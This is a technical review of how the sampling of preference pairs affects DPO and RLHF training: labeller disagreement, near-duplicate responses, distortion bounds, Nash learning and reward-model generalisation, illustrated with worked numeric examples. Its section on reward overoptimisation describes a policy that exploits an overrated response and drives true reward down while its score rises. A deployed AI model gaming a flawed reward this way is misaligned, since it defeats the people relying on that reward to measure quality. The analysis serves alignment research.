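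Large gaps between models also introduce unwanted differences, such as in response length. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the winner was at least 564 tokens longer than the loser. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens, accepting lower scores at this stage to get shorter answers. Some benchmark scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so adding more pairs did not always help.

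Results for the reasoning version of the model suggest how the two kinds of data can work together. It averaged 70.1 after supervised training. From there, reinforcement learning alone, which uses the policy's own responses, raised the average to 71.9, DPO alone on the Qwen pairs raised it to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. Zephyr's best result also came from using other models' responses first and the policy's own afterwards. The reasoning results are from single runs, and the reinforcement learning rewards included checks for correct answers as well as preferences.

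### Does supervised training on the winners help first?

When preference pairs come from other models, the usual remedy is to fine-tune the policy on the preferred responses before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended. This brings the pairs closer to on-policy, but it also shifts the reference model, from which DPO's KL penalty is measured, towards those preferred responses.

Whether that is good depends on which model is stronger. The table shows the average reward in the four-answer example at β = 1, with unlimited pairs and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the second column, the usual π_ref learns from the strong distribution (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30). In the third, the strong distribution learns from the usual π_ref.

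| Training | Weak policy, strong source | Strong policy, weak source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 1.90 |
| DPO alone | 1.20 | 2.55 |
| Supervised training on winners | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 2.68 | 1.45 |

The weak policy gains more from imitation than from DPO, and most from imitation followed by DPO. The strong policy does best with DPO alone, because imitation makes it lose good answers that the later DPO stage only partly restores.

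Experiments show that training on other models' responses can make a strong policy worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, supervised training on the preferred responses in pairs from weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on aya-3B's best responses in each language separately, it lost 4.7 points on average.

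Training on a stronger model's responses can still make a model worse. During the development of *Olmo 3*, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on a set of tests where the reasoning model averaged 70.3. Supervised training on Qwen3 32B's responses reduced the reasoning model's average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers conjecture that the responses were worse than the examples their model had already learned from.

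None of these experiments then ran DPO on the model that had imitated the preferred responses, so they measure the harm from imitation but not whether it helps DPO. Including one response from the starting model in each pair, as in *Tulu 3*, is a safer way to bring the data closer to the policy, because it doesn't require changing the policy first.

### Which conditions explain the conflicting results?

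The strength of the starting policy explains more of these results than any other factor. It accounts for the contrast between Llama and Zephyr, why UltraFeedback helped a 70B model less, and the different effects of supervised training. It also makes the small gains from aya-3B less surprising. But if only strength mattered, the weak Qwen pairs should not have helped an 8B model either, and they did.

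The quality gap explains that result and the failure of Olmo's newer response models. It may also explain why Zephyr learned more from UltraFeedback than from Llama's responses. It doesn't explain why Tang and colleagues got so little from pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000, which differed widely in quality. Both of those responses were far from what the starting policy would write. But Qwen 72B and Qwen 7B were also both stronger than the policy, and pairing them did no harm, so distance from the policy is not a complete explanation either. An experiment that varied the gap and the distance separately, with the same prompts and labeller, could settle this.

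The evidence that diversity matters is weaker. Data from a single pair of small Qwen models worked as well as the Tülu data, which came from a large pool of models, so a policy can learn a lot without a diverse source. Diversity may still matter for a policy as weak as Zephyr.

The choice of labeller matters little when the gap in quality between the paired responses is wide. In *Tulu 3*, five judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the resulting policies' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared always choosing the larger model's response with using GPT-4o's judgments. The average score was 63.4 with the first method and 62.9 with the second, and the two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. The labeller's errors could matter much more when the gap is narrow. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed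 with the recorded winner in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of their five datasets.

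## Can the sampling distribution change which response counts as preferred?

The same people, with the same opinions, can teach a model to rank answer A above answer B or below it, depending on how often a third answer turns up in the comparisons. This cannot happen under the idealised conditions described earlier: one Bradley–Terry reward that the model can represent, pairs that cover every response, and unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues rewrite the expected DPO loss in a form that makes the reason visible. Apart from a constant, it is

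$$\sum_{y,\,y'} n(y,y')\; d\Big(P(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big)$$

Here n(y,y') is the number of times labellers compare the two responses, P is the share of labellers who choose y, and d is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the two given probabilities. The fitted reward r is β log(π/π_ref) for DPO and the reward model's score in the classic procedure. The sampling distribution affects only the counts n.

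If a reward matches every true share, the sum is zero for any set of counts. If no reward can match them all, the fit will get some pairs wrong, and these will tend to be the pairs with low counts. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express, with the pair counts as weights.

### Labellers who disagree

Suppose users are judging three answers, unrelated to the four used so far. 50% rank them A, B, C, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. No Bradley–Terry reward can produce these numbers. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points and a 90% win rate to 2.20, so A would have to lead C by 2.60 points and win 93% of the time rather than 60%.

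What the fit does instead follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, and every response has its own score, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{z}\mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z}\mu(z)\,P(y\succ z)\qquad\text{for every response } y$$

The right side of the equation is the average win rate of y against a random draw from μ, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. In voting theory, ranking candidates by average win rate is called the Borda count.

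In the example, write a, b and c for the shares of A, B and C among the samples. B has a higher average win rate than A when

$$0.4a+0.5b+0.9c\;>\;0.5a+0.6b+0.6c$$

and since the shares add up to one, this simplifies to c > ¼. The table shows the fit for four values of c, with A and B equally common. The last column shows how much training at β = 0.1 changes the odds of A against B.

| Share of C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Reward of A minus B | Odds of A against B multiplied by |
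|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 49.5% | +0.25 | 12 |
| 25% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 0 | 1 |
| 33% | 56.7% | 60.0% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% | −0.46 | 0.01 |

Although nobody ranks C first, its share of the samples determines whether the fitted model ranks A or B higher, because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. More data from the same sampling distribution μ would only reduce the uncertainty in that ranking.

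It is less obvious that choosing B is a mistake. The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every rival head to head, as A does here, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this as a known failure. But four users in ten rank A last, and only one in ten ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, which its critics see as a bias towards bland answers. Either choice is defensible, but letting the choice depend on how often a model happened to write C is harder to defend.

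Some developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. In this example, that would make A the winner under every μ, since majorities prefer A to both other responses. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the ranking would still depend on μ. Keeping only the majority's choice also discards the difference between a 60% majority and a 90% one.

Labellers often disagree. Halpern and colleagues cite many studies in which people from different backgrounds and cultures judge the same outputs differently. Those studies do not show how often a change in sampling would reverse a ranking. In the example, a reversal requires a fairly close contest between A and B and a third answer that separates them.

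### Near-copies of the same answer

C's share of the samples need not reflect anything about C. Suppose a pool contains two wordings of A, two of B and one of C, and the developer compares all of them equally often. C makes up a fifth of the pool, so A ranks first. If someone adds a paraphrase of C, its share rises to a third and B ranks first, even though no one's preferences have changed.

A single model's responses to a prompt are often very alike, so a pool drawn from one model can contain many versions of one answer and few of another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call such versions approximate clones. They require that when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same reward and all the other rewards stay nearly unchanged. They prove that the standard method of fitting rewards, with a small penalty on large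 rewards, fails this requirement.

Their remedy gives each response y a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool. The loss for a pair is multiplied by both weights:

$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

In one example, three responses sit at corners of a square of side one, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9,1) lowers the weights of the first two only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The response at (1,1) keeps 0.025, and its near-copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, a little more than the original had alone. Equal weighting would have raised their share from a third to a half.

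If people's rewards change smoothly between similar responses, the weighted fit meets the requirement. It ranks responses by their average win rate against the whole space of responses, rather than against the responses the model wrote most often. The weights set how much each part of that space counts in the average. Importance weights instead shift the data towards a particular policy's responses.

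The weighted fit is stable, but its result depends on the similarity measure. In the three-answer example, B still comes first if responses like C fill more than a quarter of the space. A strange response with nothing near it also gets a large weight, even if no model would write anything similar again. Halpern and colleagues point out that users of the method no longer have to detect duplicates, but must specify when two responses count as close.

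The case study used one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Procaccia and colleagues built one dataset with extra clones and one without, then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the text. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art had the highest on the data with clones. With the weighted fit, each topic's reward was about the same on both datasets.

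They designed the example to show the problem and say it does not indicate how common clones are in practice, or that ordinary answers to the prompt would fall into such neat categories. Model outputs have been measured to be similar, so near-copies are likely in real datasets, but the evidence that they reverse a ranking comes from one synthetic example with simulated labellers. Near-copies do little harm where labellers agree, because there are then no conflicting preferences for the count of responses to decide between.

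### How much satisfaction can be lost?

A reversed ranking matters more if users care strongly about the difference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in terms of users' average utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_i(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big)$$

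κ measures how closely choices follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the learned policy. It is calculated for the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means users may get half the average utility that was possible.

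Some loss is unavoidable. Take κ = 4.6, and suppose 10.5% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and everything else 0.05. Every comparison then comes out even, because a few users who care a great deal balance many who hardly care. But the special response has an average utility of 0.105 and the others 0.045. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell which response is the special one. In general, the distortion of every such method is at least

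$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

for a large enough set of responses, which is 2.34 at κ = 4.6.

With independent pairs and no KL penalty, the classic procedure learns to always give the response with the highest average win rate. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of this expression for every sampling distribution, or 5.5 at κ = 4.6, and that for large κ the distortion can be about twice the unavoidable minimum. DPO has the same distortion in their setting.

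A limit on the KL divergence makes the problem worse if μ differs from π_ref. Consider a popular answer, a plain one and a niche one, again with κ = 4.6. For 95% of users, the utilities are 1, 0.22 and 0. The other 5% want only the niche answer. The popular answer makes up 98% of the samples and the other two 1% each, so the plain and niche answers are almost always compared with the popular one. Both usually lose to it, but the niche answer wins 5.9% of the time and the plain one 5.0%. The niche answer therefore gets a higher reward than the plain one, although users prefer the plain one in 69.5% of comparisons between the two.

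This matters only if the policy cannot give the popular answer often. Suppose π_ref gives the plain and niche answers equally often, and the popular one so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can make it common. Training then moves nearly all the probability to the niche answer, whose average utility is 0.05, when the plain answer would have given 0.21. The possible loss grows exponentially with κ. At κ = 10, one niche user in 5,000 can make the learned policy 500 times worse than the alternative, but only if the popular answer makes up more than 99.99% of the samples.

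### Pairs chosen together

The average win rate theorem assumes independent draws, and many selection rules break this assumption. In the three-answer example, suppose a rule pairs A with C or B with C, but never A with B. A's reward is then 0.41 above C's, and B's is 2.20 above C's. This puts B's reward 1.79 above A's, although 60% of users prefer A to B. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of B over A by 60 million.

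Gölz and colleagues prove that when the two responses in a pair are correlated, the distortion of the classic procedure has no upper limit for any κ, even if every pair has some chance of being compared. They point out that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Pairing the best of several samples with the worst also makes the two responses dependent. The proof concerns the worst case over all possible populations, and they do not estimate the loss on a real leaderboard or preference dataset.

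### Nash learning, and sampling from the reference model

Nash learning from human feedback estimates the win rate for each pair of responses instead of fitting a single reward, then looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. In the three-answer example, this policy always gives A, whatever μ is, because A beats both rivals. With the popular, plain and niche answers, it moves towards the plain one. Voting theorists call the unpenalised version a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for using it in place of the Borda count.

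The learned policy's distortion equals the unavoidable minimum for every κ, μ, way of drawing pairs and KL limit. The proof uses the fact that the learned policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, because that policy is among the permitted rivals. It then bounds the logistic function with a straight line, which is close enough to turn this win rate into a bound on average utility.

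The sampling distribution still affects how fast the estimates improve. The error term in the theorem grows as the rarest response gets rarer, and a pair that labellers never compare has no estimated win rate. Halpern and colleagues also note that near-copies of a response can change a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies do not.

Gölz and colleagues left open how bad the classic procedure can be when the pairs do come from π_ref. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for the version that clips rewards. If μ and π_ref are the same, the clipped version's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. If they differ, its distortion grows in proportion to κB, up to logarithmic factors, in what they call a representative regime. Here B bounds the logarithm of the probability ratio between μ and π_ref. The exponential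 loss therefore comes from the mismatch between the two distributions, not from reward modelling as such.

This is a good argument for sampling from the reference model when users disagree, and it is separate from the arguments about coverage. It is weaker for public datasets whose responses were written by other models. If each token of a 100-token response is 1.5 times as probable under one model as under the other, the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probabilities is already about 40, and a guarantee proportional to 40κ is too weak to be much use.

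Measured losses are much smaller than these bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single choice for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. A policy that could use group membership reduced this to 1.08. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text, but the ratings came from real people who disagreed.

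Brodkey and colleagues also compare two ways of choosing pairs for their method. With m candidate responses, the method needs a number of comparisons proportional to m − 1 if one response is drawn from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest. It needs a number proportional to m(m − 1)/2 if pairs are chosen uniformly at random. With ten candidates, these factors are 9 and 45.

A developer can also ask each person for more than one judgment. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under assumptions about the form of people's utilities, two comparisons per person or a choice of the best of three responses can reveal how opinions are distributed in the population. Most preference datasets do not record enough about who made which choice to use these methods.

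### A policy too small for the true reward

Even when labellers agree perfectly, the learned ranking can depend on which pairs are sampled if the fitted model cannot represent their reward. For reward models that are linear in fixed features, Halpern and colleagues report cases in which every labeller prefers one response to another but the best-fitting reward ranks them the other way round. This happens because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the other comparisons outweigh the unanimous one.

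In DPO the policy itself is the reward model, so a limited policy causes the same trouble. The three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, mentioned earlier as an objection to global coverage, shows how the pair counts control the result. The rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 2, 3 and 1, π_ref gives all three equally often, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{Z}\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big)$$

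The implied rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are βθ, −βθ and 0, and each kind of pair fits a different θ. y₁ leads y₃ by one point, which requires βθ = 1. y₂ leads y₁ by one point, which requires βθ = −0.5, and leads y₃ by two points, which requires βθ = −2. DPO fits a single θ to all the comparisons, and the result is a compromise weighted by the number of comparisons of each kind.

The compromise has the wrong sign when more than about 65% of the pairs compare y₁ with y₃ and the rest are split equally between the other two kinds of pair. The table gives the results at β = 1 with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

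| Training | Probability of y₂, the best | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs y₁ with y₃ | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, 80% y₁ with y₃, 10% of each other kind | 24% | 1.91 |
| DPO, equal counts | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, all pairs y₁ with y₂ | 51% | 2.20 |
| Best this policy can do on the penalised objective | 67% | 2.42 |

In the second and third rows, DPO favours the second-best response and leaves the policy worse than it started. With an accurate reward model, the classic procedure would avoid this because it would use the policy's own samples to find the last row.

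AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implied reward of each response during training and discards the offsets afterwards. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. Left free, they could absorb all of it and the policy would learn nothing, so they must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

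An offset that meets this condition would not change the direction of a reinforcement learning update that starts from π_ref. In the example, the condition makes the offsets of y₁ and y₂ equal. Subtracting one point from every reward leaves 1, 2 and 0, which split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the policy and 1.5, 1.5 and 0 for the offsets. All three kinds of pair now fit exactly, so βθ is −0.5 whatever the counts. At β = 1, this gives the best response 51% of the time. That is still below 67% because the theory is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays close to π_ref.

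Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained the model on pairs made from part of MMLU-Pro itself, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, which is where a too-limited policy should cause the most trouble.

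The experiments support AuxDPO as a training method more firmly than they support the explanation. The condition on the offsets consists of one equation per trained parameter. A large model has far more parameters than a dataset has responses, so usually only offsets of zero would satisfy the condition exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty on each batch and kept the offsets from shrinking to zero. They also did not test the projection argument directly by varying the pair counts on a language model.

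A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so strictly speaking its policy class is always too small. How often this reverses a preference is unknown. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a related mismatch in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At β = 0.1, an assumption behind DPO's equivalence to RLHF failed for 45.5% of preference pairs because the reward differences were too small to outweigh the reference model's bias. That failure depends on the reference model, though, and would remain even if the developer compared every pair equally often.

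## How well does what was learned hold for responses unlike those sampled?

Labellers judge one set of responses, but the reward model or policy fitted to their choices must soon score or generate others. The policy changes as it trains, developers reuse reward models on new policies, and a policy trained with DPO gives some probability to every possible text, including text that nobody compared.

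Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) separate two kinds of change in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In a prompt shift, the prompts change, as when a developer trains a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and then uses it on summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model answers them. The choice of sampled responses mainly affects how well the trained model performs under a response shift. Many experiments change prompts and responses together, which makes their results harder to interpret.

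### How a nearly perfect reward model can fail

Reinforcement learning also creates a response shift, because it makes high-scoring responses more common, both good ones and ones that the reward model overrates. Suppose the four-answer example has a fifth answer, E, which is no better than A and has a true reward of 0. The supervised model produces E once in a million tries. The reward model is exactly right about A, B, C and D but gives E a score of 10. Its mean squared error on the supervised model's responses is only 0.0001, and a test on more pairs from that model would almost never include E. The table shows the optimal policy under this reward model for different penalties.

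| Policy | Share of E | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.0001% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| β = 1 | 1% | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| β = 0.8 | 8% | 2.09 | 1.31 |
| β = 0.7 | 28% | 3.93 | 1.14 |
| β = 0.5 | 98% | 9.81 | 0.05 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, while the true reward peaks and then collapses. This is overoptimisation.

If scores have no limit, this can happen at any average error above zero. Suppose μ gives a response with probability p and the reward model overrates it by √(ε/p). This adds ε to the mean squared error, however small p is. But training multiplies the response's odds by an extra factor of exp(√(ε/p)/β), which grows faster than 1/p as p shrinks. If E were ten times rarer, its score could be 32 for the same mean squared error, and even at β = 1 the policy would produce E almost every time. A low error on sampled responses therefore doesn't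 guarantee low regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one.

Limiting the range of scores helps, as it did in the coverage bounds. If scores span at most 10 points, training at β = 0.5 can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most about 485 million. A single response whose initial odds are far below 1 in 485 million therefore can't come to dominate the model's output, although a large family of overrated responses still could.

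### From gold reward models to repeated labelling

Tracking true quality throughout training would take many human judgments, so in 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learned from those labels, and the researchers recorded both models' scores as the policy trained. The smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell.

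*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same approach to test whether fresh labels solve the problem. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered each of 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained the policy on it. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

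Overoptimisation shrank from round to round because each new reward model had learned from responses like those it would score. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design tested.

Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds so far produced much higher gold scores than the alternatives. By the fourth round, however, this model had been trained on four times as many pairs as one fitted only to the latest batch, so part of its advantage probably comes from the extra labels. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was reliable but gave up the progress from earlier rounds, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

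These models are very small, and a gold reward model also misjudges some responses, so the experiment is stronger evidence that fresh labels help than of how many rounds a large model needs.

### Reward models that rank well and train badly

A reward model can also be given unfamiliar responses because a developer trained it for a different policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The responses come mainly from 20 models.

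They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, starting from the supervised 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3 and using prompts from the Tülu preference data. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the policy as it was before PPO writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately fitted to flipped labels.

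| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 models | Tülu, alone or with Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 supervised model | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu, alone or with Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores in the table but hardly improved the policy's score. One of the reward models with flipped labels did just as well, with a policy score of 56.4.

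Malik and colleagues call a reward model "off-policy" if it comes from a different base model than the policy, whereas the term usually describes the source of the responses. One Llama-based reward model trained only on the Tülu data led to a score of 56.4. Two Tülu-based ones trained with the same data, learning rate and number of passes led to 59.5 and 60.3. All three learned from the same pairs, so this gap of three to four points must come from the starting model, not the sampling distribution.

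It is less clear why the starting model matters so much. One possible explanation is overoptimisation, because the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the untrained policy's own responses and did worse only once PPO changed the policy. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, which could push a Tülu policy towards responses typical of Llama. The scores may also differ in spread, which would change the effective strength of the KL penalty, but this seems less likely because repeating the runs with β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05 did not remove the gap.

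The Skywork result is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch in prompts, but the two datasets also differ in their responses and in size (about 80,000 pairs for Skywork and 270,000 for Tülu). The Tülu data include responses from the model that PPO trained, so sampling may account for part of the drop. The Skywork-only reward models were also mediocre at best-of-16 sampling, which suggests that they were worse at judging this policy's responses from the start. With both datasets, Tülu-based reward models led to scores of 59.8 to 60.4. A developer could separate the effects of prompts and sampling by labeling the policy's own answers to the Skywork prompts and other models' answers to the Tülu prompts.

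Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Is a separate reward model better at judging new responses?

The reward that a DPO policy implies, β log(π/π_ref), can also score responses. An explicit reward model instead computes a score by applying one extra linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. A developer can fit both to the same pairs, starting from the same language model.

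In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On test pairs from the same dataset, the two were nearly tied, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit one was three percentage points less accurate on average. Most of these tests changed both prompts and responses. To test a change in responses alone, the researchers kept UltraFeedback's test prompts, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a further-trained version of it write new answers, and used GPT-4 to label them. The explicit model was again more accurate.

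The difference also appeared in training. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. Two more rounds on new responses raised it to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled them and to 11.1% when the implicit one did.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation: implicit reward models depend more on the exact words. Their theorem covers a simple case in which every response is a single token, training doesn't change the network's internal representations, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly. For a prompt with representation h, a language model gives token v the probability

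$$\pi(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{u_v\cdot h}}{\sum_{v'}e^{u_{v'}\cdot h}}$$

where each token has its own vector u_v. The denominator is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the DPO loss, and a training step changes only the vectors of the two tokens in that pair. Two tokens that appear in no pair keep their vectors. Their implied rewards therefore stay equal throughout training, and the implicit reward model ranks them no better than a coin toss.

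The explicit reward model has a single vector that all responses share. After a training step on winner y_w and loser y_l, the score of any other response y changes in proportion to

$$h_y\cdot\big(h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big)$$

A new response gains if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's, even if it shares no words with either. This helps only if the representations already group responses in a way that matches people's preferences.

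In a controlled test with longer responses and no frozen parameters, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and always labeled agreement as preferred. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. That is far worse than chance, so learning to prefer agreement in the original wording had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement in the paraphrases.

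Results on real data are less extreme. The table shows the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters after training on UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and translations.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Paraphrasing and translation change the responses but not the prompts, so the second row shows a response shift. The explicit reward models remain more accurate, but only because they started higher. They lose 8.7 points, while the implicit ones lose 4.4. For mathematics and code, the prompts change too, and the implicit reward models are ten points more accurate. Razin and colleagues don't explain this reversal. It also fits poorly with the older study, in which explicit reward models were better even when only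 the prompts changed.

An experiment with Pythia-1B rules out one popular explanation for why implicit reward models are worse, which is that they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to tell whether a path through a graph visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model couldn't produce a single correct path, but it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one.

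### When training finds a better answer than any in the data

Shared features can also work in a developer's favour. Recall the example from Song and colleagues in which three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and only the first two appear in the comparisons. Let the true reward be the first feature plus ten times the second, which makes the rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, but that would make the unseen response the worst of the three.)

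The second response beats the first 98.9% of the time, so DPO learns that it leads by 4.5 points. Because the features are evenly spaced, a policy that is linear in them must also put the third response 4.5 points ahead of the second. If π_ref gives all three equally often, the result at β = 1 is:

| Response | In the comparisons? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes, usually loses | 33.3% | 0.01% |
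| Second | Yes, usually wins | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| Third | No | 33.3% | 98.9% |

DPO has found the best response without any comparison that includes it, and the average reward rises from 5.5 to 9.95.

Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and drew preference pairs from only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In another simulation, each of 500 responses had its own parameter, and the pairs included only half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the half left out, but the pairs contained no information about which of those responses were good.

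The linear policy succeeds because the true reward continues in a straight line. If the third response instead had a reward of 2, perhaps because readers like a trait in moderation but find it annoying in excess, the comparisons and the trained policy would be the same, but the average reward would fall from 2.83 to 2.04. Similarly, DPO on pairs in which three bold headings were preferred to two produced a model that wrote 81. Someone has to look at what the trained policy writes to tell the good case from the bad one, because the training pairs alone don't show the difference.

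### Why preferred responses become less likely

In the linear example, the probability of the response that labellers preferred fell from 33% to 1.1%. This is called likelihood displacement, which is common in real DPO training and can happen even while the loss improves. Suppose β = 0.1, and the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 5 while that of the rejected one falls by 15. The policy's implied chance that the preferred response is better rises from 50% to 73%, although that response is now about 150 times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

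If every response had its own parameter, a training step on a single pair would always make the winner more likely. Shared features change this. In a linear policy, one step on a pair changes the score inside the softmax, for any response y, in proportion to

$$\phi(y)\cdot\big(\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)\big)$$

For the winner, this is the squared length of its feature vector minus its overlap with the loser. In the three-response example, both quantities are ½, so the winner's score doesn't change. The third response's score rises, so the winner loses probability. If the overlap were larger, the step would lower the winner's score.

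Kim and colleagues, in their work on sampling quality in DPO, showed this kind of interference in a language model. In their single-pair experiment, a response similar in meaning to the winner also gained probability, while an unrelated one barely changed. After a step on the whole dataset, many winners lost probability. They suggest this happened because each pair's update also affects responses with related meanings, and these side effects can together outweigh the direct effect on a given winner.

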